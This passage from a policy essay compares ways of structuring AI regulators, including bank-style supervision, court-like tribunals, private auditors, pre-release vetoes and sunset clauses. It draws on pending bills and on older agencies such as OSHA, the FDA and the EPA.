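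The strongest argument for discretion is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills wants officials to supervise AI developers as they do banks, by reading internal documents, interviewing staff and observing meetings. They would usually offer informal advice, but could delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious risk. Wills accepts that such officials may act arbitrarily, grow too close to the companies or expand their own remit. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervisors often work effectively despite limited oversight.

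The Fable case is good evidence that officials will improvise a power to stop a model if no law gives them one. It is weaker evidence against the kind of supervision Wills has in mind, since a statute could require written reasons and allow an appeal. The European Commission already has to give a company its preliminary findings before fining it. The disagreement is therefore more about how much procedure officials should have to follow than about whether they should have discretion, and procedure helped make older agencies slow.

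### Where it could end up

An AI regulator could become a court-like tribunal, an office that checks audits and paperwork, or a body that keeps testing models and revising its rules. Signs of all three had appeared by late 2026.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. No other agency could suspend the model. This would protect developers from a repeat of the Fable order, but it would also make the department a litigant that has to build a case before it acts. Unlike California's commission,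 which became a judge, an American AI regulator seems more likely to become a party in court.

Private auditing has advanced further. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September under which the state will approve independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems. Developers don't have to use one. Connecticut has a pilot for up to five such bodies, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require an assessment every six months. An earlier version of California's bill would have created a state commission to write the auditors' standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law made an existing agency responsible for approving the organizations.

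*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this approach. A government commission would license several private regulators, and a developer that one of them certified would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. The private regulators could try different methods and specialize in new fields. The government would audit them periodically and could decline to renew a licence. However, developers might choose the most lenient regulator, and the government would have to notice this from the regulator's files.

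Kalkar and colleagues worry more about money and access. Developers today usually decide what outside evaluators may test, how long they have and what they may publish, and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. Otherwise, a government office could spend its time confirming that audits took place without learning whether the models were safe.

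The agency could work from documents without being passive. Wisconsin's compensation agency relied on insurers' reports, but it publicly ranked the insurers by how promptly they paid. An AI regulator could publish a similar table showing which developers' auditors had found problems and how long each developer took to fix them.

California may yet build a more active regulator. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. These are only recommendations, and Newsom vetoed a bill with some similar provisions in 2024. In Congress, the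 FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Senate bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation.

Public attention is currently high enough to support such laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. Bernstein's theory of regulatory ageing would predict that many of these voters will stop paying attention once a law passes, though another serious incident could renew their interest.

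A few years of records would make it easier to tell these outcomes apart:

| Outcome | Who starts most of the work | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Court-like tribunal | Companies that contest orders, and people who complain | Lawyers hold most posts, and decisions turn on earlier decisions |
| Checker of audits and paperwork | Developers and auditors, through their filings | Staff answer every report on time but have tested few models |
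| Tester and rule writer | The regulator | Staff find some problems before the companies report them, and regularly replace old rules |

The European Commission doesn't yet fit any row well. It started its own inquiries within a month of gaining its powers, but did so by sending out questions. Bennett argues in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with the AI industry. He wants officials who each follow one company continuously and can see its internal information.

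### Safeguards and what they cost

**A separate tribunal.** Arizona moved its insurance fund out of the commission that judged claims but left the safety inspectors there. Federal workplace law goes further by giving disputes to a separate agency. OSHA inspects and issues citations, and employers who object go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. OSHA has therefore never had to choose between inspecting workplaces and hearing cases. But the two agencies disagreed about who should interpret OSHA's rules until 1991, when the Supreme Court sided with the Labor Department, OSHA's parent. In April 2023 the Review Commission lost its quorum, which left it with too few members to decide anything, and contested cases had to wait. An AI tribunal with 20 cases a year would cost little to run, but a single vacancy could delay all of them.

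A legislature can reserve staff for work that nobody has requested, such as testing models, or set a minimum amount of it. Mine safety law sets a minimum by requiring several inspections of each underground mine every year. This has kept inspectors in the mines, although the Labor Department's inspector general found that in fiscal year 2006 the mine safety agency had missed required inspections at about one in seven underground coal mines. The minimum at least made the shortfall visible. At an AI regulator, reserving staff for testing would make filings wait longer. If 20 of the 36 European evaluators only tested models, the other 16 would have 25,600 hours a year for filings, and the 3,000 companies in the example would need 45,000. Testers who work closely with a developer may also come to sympathize with it, and a developer can offer them a much better salary.

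**Expiry dates.** ARI's whole plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to make AI companies renew their right to operate every ten years. American states have tried expiry dates on agencies since 1976, when Colorado passed the first "sunset" law. About three dozen states had one by the early 1980s, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs. Legislators spent a lot of time on the reviews these laws required, and mostly abolished minor boards.

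Nine years may suit a statute, but it is far too long for a technical rule. If *v* is 0.5, only about 1 per cent of answers would last nine years before events reopened them. Shorter periods have a drawback, because a company that dislikes a rule can try to block its renewal, which is usually easier than getting the rule repealed.

**Scheduled review.** A rule with a review date stays in force while the agency reconsiders it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls for frequent review at an AI agency because ordinary rulemaking is too slow to keep up. The Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, but the agency has often been late. It left its 1978 limit for lead in the air unchanged for thirty years, then cut it to a tenth of the old level in 2008, after a lawsuit to enforce the deadline forced a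 review. If an agency has many such deadlines, judges and litigants may end up deciding what it works on next.

Review also needs definitions that staff can settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI incident reporting with a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. An AI rule that took as long to write would be out of date by the time it was issued.

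**A veto before release** has the best record of these safeguards, because the FDA's veto gave drug companies a reason to cooperate. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants licences for AI developers, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a power to block unsafe models. The main drawback is delay. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that a 2025 presidential order had to cap reviews of new nuclear reactors at 18 months. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that companies recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the regulator would have six models under review at any one time if each review took 90 days, and 36 if each took 18 months.

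A deadline limits delay but can make the veto meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory federal testing under which a developer could release its model if the testers ran out of time. The testers couldn't block a release in any case. The requirement would therefore depend on the testing centre having enough staff, and a company could avoid it by releasing a model when the centre was busy. American drug law had a similar default until 1962.

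A veto also makes the agency wait for applications, like an accident board, and gives politicians a way to punish a company they dislike. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a lighter alternative, in which developers would register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested them. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. This avoids a queue, and the registry's staff would learn what every developer was building. But officials could misuse a suspension as easily as an export control. A law could make each suspension expire within, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it, although 30 days is a long time for a company that releases a new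 model every few months.
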